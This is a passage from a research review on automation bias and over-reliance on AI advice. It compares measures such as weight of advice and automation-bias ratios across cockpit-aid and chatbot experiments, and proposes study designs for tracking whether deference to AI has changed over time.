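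Researchers don't agree on which of these cases count as over-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares the competing definitions. The traditional one counts every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice, which would be all 585 cases in the ear study. A newer one counts only the cases in which the person was right at first, which leaves 174. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used the traditional definition and ten that used the newer one. Over-reliance figures from those experiments may therefore differ by a factor of three for the same behaviour.

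When people estimate a number, researchers usually calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Someone who guesses 400 jellybeans, sees advice of 800 and settles on 600 has a weight of 0.5. The weight would be the same whether the jar held 600 jellybeans, so that the advice led to the correct answer, or 400, so that it led the person away from a correct first guess. The weight can also be extreme or undefined when the first guess is close or equal to the advice. A person who guesses 790, sees 800 and answers 820 has a weight of 3, while the weight for a person who first guesses 800 is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

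### The ratios in the ear study

Hedman and colleagues reported the AI's influence on people's diagnoses as ratios, which come from Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. The one they call automation bias is

[D ÷ (N − D)] ÷ [K ÷ (N − K)],

where D is the number of right answers that people dropped after wrong advice, K is the number they kept, and N is the number of all cases, including those with right advice. With D = 174, K = 148 and N = 5,439, the ratio is 1.2. A companion ratio has the same form but measures resistance to good advice. It replaces D with the wrong answers that people kept despite right advice (746) and K with those they corrected (784), which gives 0.94.

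Hedman and colleagues take an automation bias ratio above 1 to mean that the AI misled people. But N is so large here that the ratio nearly equals D ÷ K, so it rises above 1 only when people drop more than half of their right answers. A group that dropped 45 percent of them would score below 1, although the advice had clearly done harm. The ratio also depends on how many irrelevant cases N includes. If N covered only the 322 right answers that were followed by wrong advice, the ratio would be 1.4 instead of 1.2, even though people did the same things.

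This threshold leads to a doubtful conclusion about experience. The accuracy of doctors with at least 11 years of clinical work fell from 56 to 36 percent on the three photographs. Their ratio was 0.9, however, and Hedman and colleagues write that incorrect suggestions did not mislead them.

| Clinical experience | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with wrong advice | Drop, in points | Share of accuracy lost | Automation bias ratio |
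|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 51% | 1.4 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 36% | 1.1 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 36% | 0.9 |

*The drops and shares come from rounded percentages.*

The most experienced doctors did best by the ratio and worst by the drop in points. They started with more right answers, so their drop was slightly larger even though they were less likely to give up a right answer. With only 34 doctors in that group and three photographs, the differences in the drop could easily be chance. The table still shows that two measures can rank the same people in opposite orders.

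### Why hard questions change the figures

A little algebra explains much of the disagreement between the measures. Let a be people's accuracy alone and r their reversal rate. Suppose that everyone who would have been wrong alone also ends up with the aid's wrong answer, which is roughly what happens when a question has one tempting mistake. Then

following rate = 1 − a × (1 − r), and drop from baseline = a × r.

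If people give up 40 percent of their right answers whatever the task, their tendency to defer is the same on easy and hard tasks. On an easy task that they get right 95 percent of the time alone, their following rate is 43 percent and the drop is 38 points. On a hard task that they get right 45 percent of the time alone, the following rate is 73 percent and the drop is 18 points. They seem much more biased on the hard task if we measure bias by the following rate, but much less biased if we measure it by the drop.

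The early cockpit tasks were easy to do without an aid, while the chatbot experiments mostly used puzzles and trivia that people often got wrong. The rates at which people follow the two kinds of aid would therefore probably differ even if people were equally inclined to defer to both.

### The old and new results side by side

The table compares Skitka's flights with Shaw and Nave's first laboratory experiment and the unpaid groups in the three larger experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

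| Experiment | Following rate on wrong advice | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with a failing aid | Drop, in points | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, wrong instructions | 65% | Not measured | 35% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Skitka, events the aid missed | Does not apply | 97% | 59% | 38 | 39% |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | 80%, where people asked | 46% | 32% | 14 | 31% |
| Marcoccia, film details | Not reported | 28% | 9% | 18 | 67% |

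Someone could make chatbots look more or less dangerous than cockpit alarms by choosing which measure to report. People followed Shaw and Nave's chatbot at a higher rate than Skitka's monitoring aid, but Skitka's aid lowered accuracy by more than twice as many points as either chatbot. The share of accuracy lost was largest on Marcoccia's film questions and smallest on Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

These rankings also depend on which errors are compared and what baseline is assumed. Skitka's 65 percent figure is for commission errors, while her 38-point figure is for omission errors. She had no baseline for commission errors. If students would never have made them without the aid, wrong instructions lowered accuracy by about 65 points, far more than in any other row.

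Shaw and Nave's 14-point drop in accuracy is an average that includes the 47 percent of problems on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot did no harm on those problems, and the rest were of ordinary difficulty for the people who asked about them, accuracy fell by about 27 points where people asked. That is 59 percent of their unaided accuracy, which would put the puzzles well above Skitka's missed events in the last column.

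Marcoccia's participants could also decline to answer, so their wrong answers rose by about 44 points while their right answers fell by only 18. Skitka's students could not say "I don't know" about a gauge, so an event they missed counted as an error. If leaving a question blank is as bad as answering it wrongly, 18 is the right number to compare with Skitka's 38. Otherwise, 44 is the better comparison.

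Dratsch's mammogram study does not fit into the table because it has no unaided baseline. It only compares accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, which differed by about 60 percentage points for inexperienced radiologists. The ear study shows that such a difference can overstate the harm from wrong advice. Its participants were right 83 percent of the time with right advice and 25 percent with wrong advice, a difference of 58 points. Only 16 of those points are harm from wrong advice. Another 16 are the benefit of right advice, and the other 26 are there because the photographs with wrong advice were harder to begin with. The split may have been quite different for the mammograms, but nobody can tell without a baseline.

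### What else changed between the eras

Even with a shared measure, these experiments would not be comparable, because the aids failed at very different rates. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, the fictitious ear classifier on three of 21 photographs, Shaw and Nave's chatbot on about half of the problems and Marcoccia's on nearly everything. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, cite an experiment by Carragher and Hancock in which people adjusted how much they relied on a system to its actual accuracy without being told what it was. Merely telling people that a system is more accurate also makes them follow it more. If people in the chatbot experiments noticed some of the many errors, those errors should have made them warier, so how often they followed the chatbot may understate how often people follow one that is usually right.

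They may not have noticed, though, because errors also differ in how easily people can detect them. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught altered digits at a rate 51 percentage points higher than errors that took specialist knowledge to recognise. That gap is far wider than the difference in following rates between Skitka's experiment and Shaw and Nave's, and it arose within a single experiment. Skitka's students also had an accurate gauge in view. Shaw and Nave's participants could test an answer by arithmetic, and Marcoccia's had only their memory of a film unless they looked elsewhere. A chatbot experiment with no contrary evidence on the screen can't show that people ignore such evidence.

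Skitka's aid displayed its messages whether or not students wanted them, while chatbot users usually have to ask. Kokje and colleagues tested this difference with a face-matching task, in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI model was right for 92.5 percent of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 people saw its verdict immediately for half of the pairs and could press a key to see it for the other half. They followed the advice more often when they had asked for it. People presumably pressed the key mostly when they were unsure, so asking may not have made them more deferential. Either way, the following rate will tend to be higher among people who chose to consult a chatbot than among people who received an alert unprompted.

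But when people saw the verdict only after giving an answer that contradicted it, they followed it less than when it was on the screen from the start. They rejected more correct advice as well as more incorrect advice. Two-stage experiments may therefore find less deference than single-stage experiments with the same people and the same aid. However, they add a step that few people take in ordinary life, while single-stage experiments can't show whether the aid influenced people or they would have given the same answer anyway. Eckhardt and colleagues found 36 articles in which participants gave a first answer and 35 in which they did not.

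A fair comparison also has to account for money and feedback. Together they lowered the following rate in Shaw and Nave's third experiment by 22 points, more than the 15-point gap between their first experiment and Skitka's. In *For Those About to Rely*, Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann (2024) classified 55 experiments on reliance and found that 24 tied pay to performance, while 40 gave no feedback in at least part of the experiment. They rated the stakes as low in 44.

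The studies also differ in their participants. Some of the early work used airline pilots, but 47 of the 71 articles in the survey by Eckhardt and colleagues recruited people from online marketplaces, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less susceptible to automation bias. The paper takes this as a sign that education and training can reduce the bias. That may be right, but people who apply to a military academy already differ from the public before they are trained. Either way, researchers could mistake a change in participants for a change in the technology's effect.

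### The problem of realism

In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, a review presented at the CHI conference, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that research on reliance largely overlooks the need for realistic decisions. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) makes a related criticism about medicine, where systems that offer a second opinion often disappoint outside the laboratory.

The old and new experiments were probably unrealistic in different ways, so their distortions are unlikely to cancel out in a comparison. Skitka's students had never used her aid before, so they knew it only from her instructions and the flights. Participants in a ChatGPT experiment may have used it for years and formed habits that suited a much lower error rate than they meet in the experiment. The experiment then measures how people behave when a familiar tool suddenly becomes unreliable, rather than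 how they treat an unfamiliar alarm. To be comparable, an older experiment would have had to secretly sabotage an instrument that pilots already used every day.

The tasks also leave out different parts of ordinary work. A simulated flight keeps the competing demands of a cockpit but removes the danger. A single trivia question also involves no danger, and it gives people little reason to care about the answer. People who use a chatbot for their own work may be more careful because they have to live with the result, or less careful because they have many other things to do. Raees and colleagues conclude that getting people to engage with advice has drawbacks, which suggests that checking may look easier in a laboratory, where people have nothing else to do, than it is in ordinary work.

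### When a reply has no single answer

The measures so far assume that a person gives one answer and the aid gives another. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that this assumption does not hold for much chatbot use. People refine a request over many turns, so there may be no independent first answer to compare with the last one. A reply can be partly right, and a user may adopt its plan while rejecting some of its facts. When someone asks whether to leave a job or a partner, researchers may have no correct answer to score against.

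One suggestion is to measure how much of a chatbot's text survives into the final version, for example by counting the edits. This would capture use that a yes-or-no measure misses, but it would reveal little about errors. Suppose a chatbot drafts a 300-word letter with one wrong date. A user who corrects the date and keeps everything else has relied on the draft almost completely without letting an error through. Another user who rewrites every sentence but keeps the date has made many more edits and still accepted the error.

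Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that a person over-relies on a chatbot when they rely on it and don't get the result they wanted. This definition works for questions without a right answer, but it counts bad luck as over-reliance. For example, a person may follow sensible career advice and then lose the new job in a recession. The paper's definition of under-reliance is more careful, because it applies only if relying on the chatbot would have brought success. Over-reliance should likewise require that the person would have done better without the chatbot. That condition would make the definition a version of the unaided baseline.

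Their suggestion to record what people do to verify an answer is more useful for a comparison with older aids, because Manzey's click records already provide this for a simulated life-support system. They also suggest plotting how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are right, which would show whether people can tell good answers from bad ones.

Researchers could also make long replies easier to compare with the old measures by breaking them into parts. Suppose a chatbot drafts a safety notice that needs ten facts, and the researchers make one of them false and leave out another. They can then count a commission error if a participant leaves the false fact in the final notice, and an omission error if the participant doesn't add the missing one. A second group would write the notice from the same source documents without a chatbot. The researchers could then compare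 the two error rates with Skitka's, although notices and gauges still differ in how hard they are to check.

### Experiments that would settle it

In the most direct design, everyone does the same task. One group gets advice from an old-style aid, another gets identical advice from a chatbot, and a third works alone. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, use a similar design to compare ChatGPT with human advisers, asking students to detect AI-generated fake news. To study automation bias, researchers could replace the human advisers with an alert that gives the same answers as the chatbot.

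Researchers should choose at random which items come with wrong advice for each person. In the ear study, everyone got wrong advice on the same three photographs, which happened to be hard. If each item comes with wrong advice for some people, right advice for others and none for the rest, its difficulty can't distort the comparison.

An alert and a chatbot differ in several ways, so comparing them directly would not show much about which difference mattered. A better study would add the features one at a time, testing a bare answer, the same answer with a written explanation, the same text in a chat window with prepared replies to common questions, and finally a free conversation. In the free conversation, the chatbot may withdraw a wrong answer when someone questions it. Participants would then no longer all receive the same advice, so researchers would have to report results separately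 for those who received a correction.

Such an experiment would need to be larger than most earlier ones. If each person received one piece of wrong advice, and 40 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other followed it, the experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The loan experiment by He, which came closest to this design, had 306 people in five groups.

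Researchers could also rerun an old task with an LLM assistant in place of the original aid. Lyell's prescribing experiment would suit this because it had an unaided baseline and covered both kinds of error. The assistant could review each list of drugs, missing a dangerous combination for some patients and warning against a safe drug for others. Separating the two mistakes would also show how much harm each does, since Lyell's software always made them together. The researchers would have to retest the original alerts as well. Otherwise, a difference from the 2017 results could come from changes in medical students rather than from the assistant.

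To track changes over time, researchers would need to repeat a task every year with the same questions and planted errors, and with new participants recruited in the same way. They could include an old-style alert each time as a control. If people became warier of both aids, the cause would probably be general, such as a change in who signs up for experiments. Growing wariness of the chatbot alone would more likely come from people's experience with chatbots.

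A yearly study should also measure people's deference separately from the chatbot's accuracy. Suppose people always follow 70 percent of wrong answers. If a chatbot's error rate falls from 10 to 2 percent, they will adopt 1.4 wrong answers per hundred instead of 7, even though they are just as ready to defer. The study could measure deference by showing people stored wrong answers, and harm by having them use a live model.

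A meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many experiments, would be cheaper than any of these. It could estimate how the reversal rate varies with the type of aid while adjusting for error rate, difficulty, payment and the other differences. Researchers would have to publish full counts of first answers, advice and final answers, as Hedman and colleagues did, so that others could calculate the same measure for every experiment.

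The adjustment can work only if the features vary separately. If every old aid came with an accurate gauge and no chatbot did, no statistical model could separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the missing gauge. There are also many features to adjust for, with 56 characteristics for 55 experiments in the classification by Schaschek and colleagues. The most valuable new experiments would therefore test unusual combinations, such as a simple alert that gives wrong answers to hard puzzles, or a chatbot that misreports a gauge in plain view.

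## Has the bias grown or shrunk over time?

The evidence does not yet show whether automation bias has grown or shrunk, partly because the question can mean three things. People in general may defer to machines more or less than they did in the 1990s. They may defer more or less to a new language model than to the one before it. Or one person's deference may change over months of using a chatbot. The answers could differ, since users might become warier with experience even if each new model is more convincing than the last.

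### Across decades

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the most prominent verdict in one of its headings, "Automation bias persists with new AI tools". The report is a review of research that grew out of an intergovernmental summit in 2023.

Bengio and colleagues write in a heading that automation bias "persists", but the studies they cite show only that it still occurs, not that it is as strong as ever. For older automation, they cite the 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick and the review by Goddard and colleagues. For AI, they cite studies such as Dratsch's mammogram experiment and Qazi's first trial with GPT-4o. They do not describe any of these studies as comparing an older aid with a newer one or repeating an earlier measurement.

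Comparing the experiments' results cannot show whether the bias has grown or shrunk, because several of the experiments, including Dratsch's and Qazi's, did not measure how people performed without the aid.

Bengio and colleagues also count as evidence of automation bias an experiment in which a chatbot helped people to write. The chatbot shifted the opinions in the text, and the writers' own opinions, towards those it suggested. This result is evidence of influence, but it fits poorly with their definition of automation bias, which involves discounting contradictory information. Someone who adopts a suggested opinion may have had none to discount.

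They add that evidence of automation bias with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. That means more studies have found the bias, which would happen even if the bias were shrinking, as long as more researchers were looking for it.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. It covers what causes the bias, whether it occurs alongside other biases, whether explanations or knowledge of AI reduce it, and how individuals differ, but not whether the bias has changed over time. The studies appeared between 2015 and April 2025, and 20 of them came out in 2023 or 2024, which leaves few earlier ones for comparison. The review also excludes preprints and conference papers, where much of the research on LLM assistants first appears.

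Romeo and Conti confirm some findings from reviews of older aids, and they again identify professional expertise and the effort of checking as influences on the bias. People may therefore defer to newer AI for much the same reasons they deferred to older aids, though this does not show that they defer as much.

### What the meta-analyses measured

A meta-analysis could detect a trend by testing whether results vary with the year of publication. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. It recorded publication dates as a possible influence on the results, but its results section does not mention an effect of date. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, a period that ended only a few months after the release of ChatGPT, so they mostly show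 how people used earlier kinds of AI.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination scored 0.54 standard deviations lower than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, and 0.46 higher than people alone when people were better than the AI. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, which lets researchers compare results from different tasks.)

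When people choose between an AI's answer and another, the shortfall can only come from overruling good advice, not from over-reliance, because a person who always accepts the AI's answer scores exactly as well as the AI. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. So for every 100 reviews, people overruled the AI four more times when it was right than when it was wrong.

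When the same researchers asked people to classify photographs of birds, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, people alone 81 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people will become worse at spotting models' mistakes as models outperform them at more tasks. But this is a guess based on comparing different tasks, since none of these results tracks one task over time.

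*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, drew on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants to examine whether people prefer AI or humans, according to MIT Sloan. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment, such as predicting a product's sales. Otherwise they preferred humans. In one version of the analysis, people preferred AI by 0.20 standard deviations in the first situation, and preferred humans by 0.70 when AI seemed less capable and personal treatment was still unnecessary.

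The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists publication year among the characteristics the researchers tested. However, the articles date from 2000 to 2022, so even a clear trend in them would be weak evidence about chatbots. A preference for AI also differs from automation bias, because preferring the more accurate source is reasonable. The findings do suggest that people will prefer AI for more tasks as they come to see it as more capable.

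In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people who had responded either to AI or to a human in the same role. They found that people had clearly become less negative about AI over time. The accompanying analysis file, *DESCRIPTIVE STATISTICS*, divides the results by period.

| Published | Number of results | All responses | Judgements, such as of competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
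|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No estimate |
| 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onwards | 300 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

*Differences in standard deviations. A negative number means that people responded less favourably to AI than to a human. The newest studies date from 2023.*

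By the 2020s, people judged AI about as favourably as they judged humans. They still behaved somewhat less favourably towards AI than towards humans, and the apparent improvement in behaviour since 2015–2019 could be due to chance. The earliest period has only 14 results, so its figures may reflect a few unusual studies.

Changes in the experiments could explain part of the trend. People were averse to AI when the alternative was a human expert (−0.27) but not when it was a non-expert (0.01). If later researchers more often compared AI with ordinary people, the average would have risen even if nobody's attitude had changed. Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

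This trend cannot show whether automation bias has grown or shrunk, because it does not separate good advice from bad. People who are less averse to AI may follow more of its wrong answers, more of its right answers, or both. The fall in trust that surveys have found since 2022 does not show it either, since people often rely on chatbots they say they doubt.

A change in who takes part in experiments could also make the bias appear to grow or shrink over time. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and gave them problems in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their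 own work. Studies that did find bias in experts doing such tasks found much weaker evidence of it.

That pattern rests on only 13 studies, though, and a study may also find no bias because it is too small.

### Across generations of models

To compare models fairly, researchers would have to give similar people the same task with an older and a newer model. Some existing experiments come close. Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to newer chatbots and found that the best ones answered most of them correctly. But they did not show those answers to new participants, so they measured how the models had improved without testing whether people use them differently.

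In the SUV experiments by Spatharioti and colleagues, people who saw plain text from GPT-3 did worse on the difficult pair than people with the newer GPT-3.5. The gap may only reflect how many people got a wrong figure, because the researchers had controlled which facts GPT-3 received, so it doesn't show that people deferred more to the older model.

Qazi's team ran one trial with GPT-4o and another with ChatGPT-5.1. The team planted the errors in both trials, so neither shows whether doctors find a newer model's own mistakes harder to catch.

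Romeo and Conti, drawing on a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, report that greater accuracy can make automation bias more likely because people trust the system more and examine its output less. Consistent with this, doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high. But in Dzindolet's soldier-detection experiment, the detector's overall accuracy did not affect how often students erred when it was wrong. The effect of accuracy may depend on whether people have had enough time and feedback to notice how accurate the system is.

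The mistakes that remain may also be harder to detect. If developers fix the obvious ones first, people will catch a smaller share of the rest, even if they are just as careful as before. Beck's participants, for example, were far better at catching altered digits than errors that took specialist knowledge to spot.

If newer models make fewer but subtler errors, people could follow wrong advice at a higher rate and still be harmed less. Suppose people accept 30 percent of a chatbot's obvious errors and 80 percent of its subtle ones. An older model makes 20 errors in 100 answers, some of them obvious, and a newer one makes four, all subtle. People would accept a larger share of the newer model's errors, but only about three wrong answers in 100, compared with at least six from the older model.

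| In 100 answers | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 12 | 0 |
| Subtle errors | 8 | 4 |
| Obvious errors accepted (30%) | 3.6 | 0 |
| Subtle errors accepted (80%) | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| All errors accepted | 10 | 3.2 |
| Following rate on wrong advice | 50% | 80% |

The share of wrong answers that people accept rises from 50 to 80 percent, but the number they accept falls from 10 to 3.2 per 100 answers. People are no more deferential than before, because they respond to each kind of error as they did earlier. Someone who saw only the percentages would conclude that the bias had grown, while someone who counted only accepted errors might conclude that it had shrunk.

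If the rate had risen because people stopped checking, the bias would have grown, but accepted errors would still have fallen from 10 to 3.2. A stronger bias can therefore do less harm when the model is more accurate.

The harm also depends on how much people use the chatbot and what they use it for. Someone who asks the newer model a little over three times as many questions will accept as many errors as before. If people start asking about medicines instead of films because the model is better, a smaller number of accepted errors could do more damage.

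People also have fewer chances to learn from failure as models improve. In the example, they catch one error in every 10 answers with the older model and one in every 125 with the newer one. A user of the newer model could go for weeks without noticing a mistake, even though 4% of its answers are wrong.

### In the same person over time

People respond to an aid's failures within a single session. The students in Manzey's experiment followed fewer wrong diagnoses after seeing one early failure, and the effect lasted for the few hours the experiment ran. In Srinivasan and Thomason's preliminary study, people's reliance rose and fell with their trust.

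Srinivasan and Thomason also found that an assistant could counteract these swings. In some of their experiments, it gave reasons for its answer when a person's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance (over-reliance and under-reliance combined) by up to 38 percent. The same person may therefore need encouragement at one point and a warning at another, even within an hour.

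What happens over weeks or months is much less clear. Bengio and colleagues write that little research has followed the same people over time as they use chatbots regularly. As an early example, they cite a randomised study of companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support. Whether users of such a chatbot become lonelier or more dependent is a different question from whether they accept its wrong answers.

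Interviews cover longer periods but rely on memory. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes a doctoral student who relied heavily on ChatGPT for statistical programming, then found they had forgotten how to do it themselves. Over two years, the student came to use it less. They now use it as a starting point for finding literature and for tasks that do not need to be completely accurate.

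This is the change one would hope for after a bad experience, and it seems to have lasted longer than a laboratory session. But it is one person's account, and the student's laboratory had recently banned using LLMs to enter data and generate text, which reinforced the change. The student may also check the remaining answers no more carefully than before. Someone who asks a chatbot half as many questions but still accepts every answer encounters fewer errors without becoming less biased.

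Other users seem to become more dependent. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries while they went without LLMs. All of them reported that using LLMs had made it harder for them to learn skills. Some avoided tasks they had only done with a chatbot's help, and one said they would not have joined the study if they'd had a coding assignment to do at the time. Participants also felt they had to use LLMs to stay competitive.

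The diaries record how dependent people felt, not how often they accepted wrong answers. A person can depend on a chatbot for all their code and still test every piece. But people who lose a skill, or never learn it, have less knowledge to check an answer against.

There is some evidence that clinicians lose skill after they start using AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, in which clinicians were worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after it was introduced. The study was observational, so something else that changed during those months may explain the decline. It also measured how well clinicians worked without AI, not how they responded to its mistakes.

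Lost skill could look like a growing bias. Suppose that when a chatbot gives a person wrong advice, they follow it in a quarter of the cases they would have answered correctly alone and in all the cases they would have answered incorrectly. If a year of heavy use lowers their unaided accuracy from 80 to 60 percent, the share of wrong advice they follow rises from 40 to 55 percent, even though they are no more likely to defer when they know the right answer.

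Comparing experienced users with new ones would not avoid this problem, and it would also introduce selection bias. People who lose faith in a chatbot may stop using it, so those still using it after two years will tend to be the ones who trusted it most or had the best experience with it. They could look more deferential than new users even if using the chatbot had not made anyone more deferential.

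Employers could help fill the gap. Bengio and colleagues mention a proposal for "reliance drills", in which organisations periodically test whether their staff rely too much on AI. If an organisation planted errors of similar difficulty every few months, it could track whether the same employees caught more or fewer of them. The drills might themselves change how much employees rely on AI, though, because an employee who learns of a planted error has just seen the system fail. To find out how people change without that reminder, an organisation would need to leave some employees out of the early drills and test them later.
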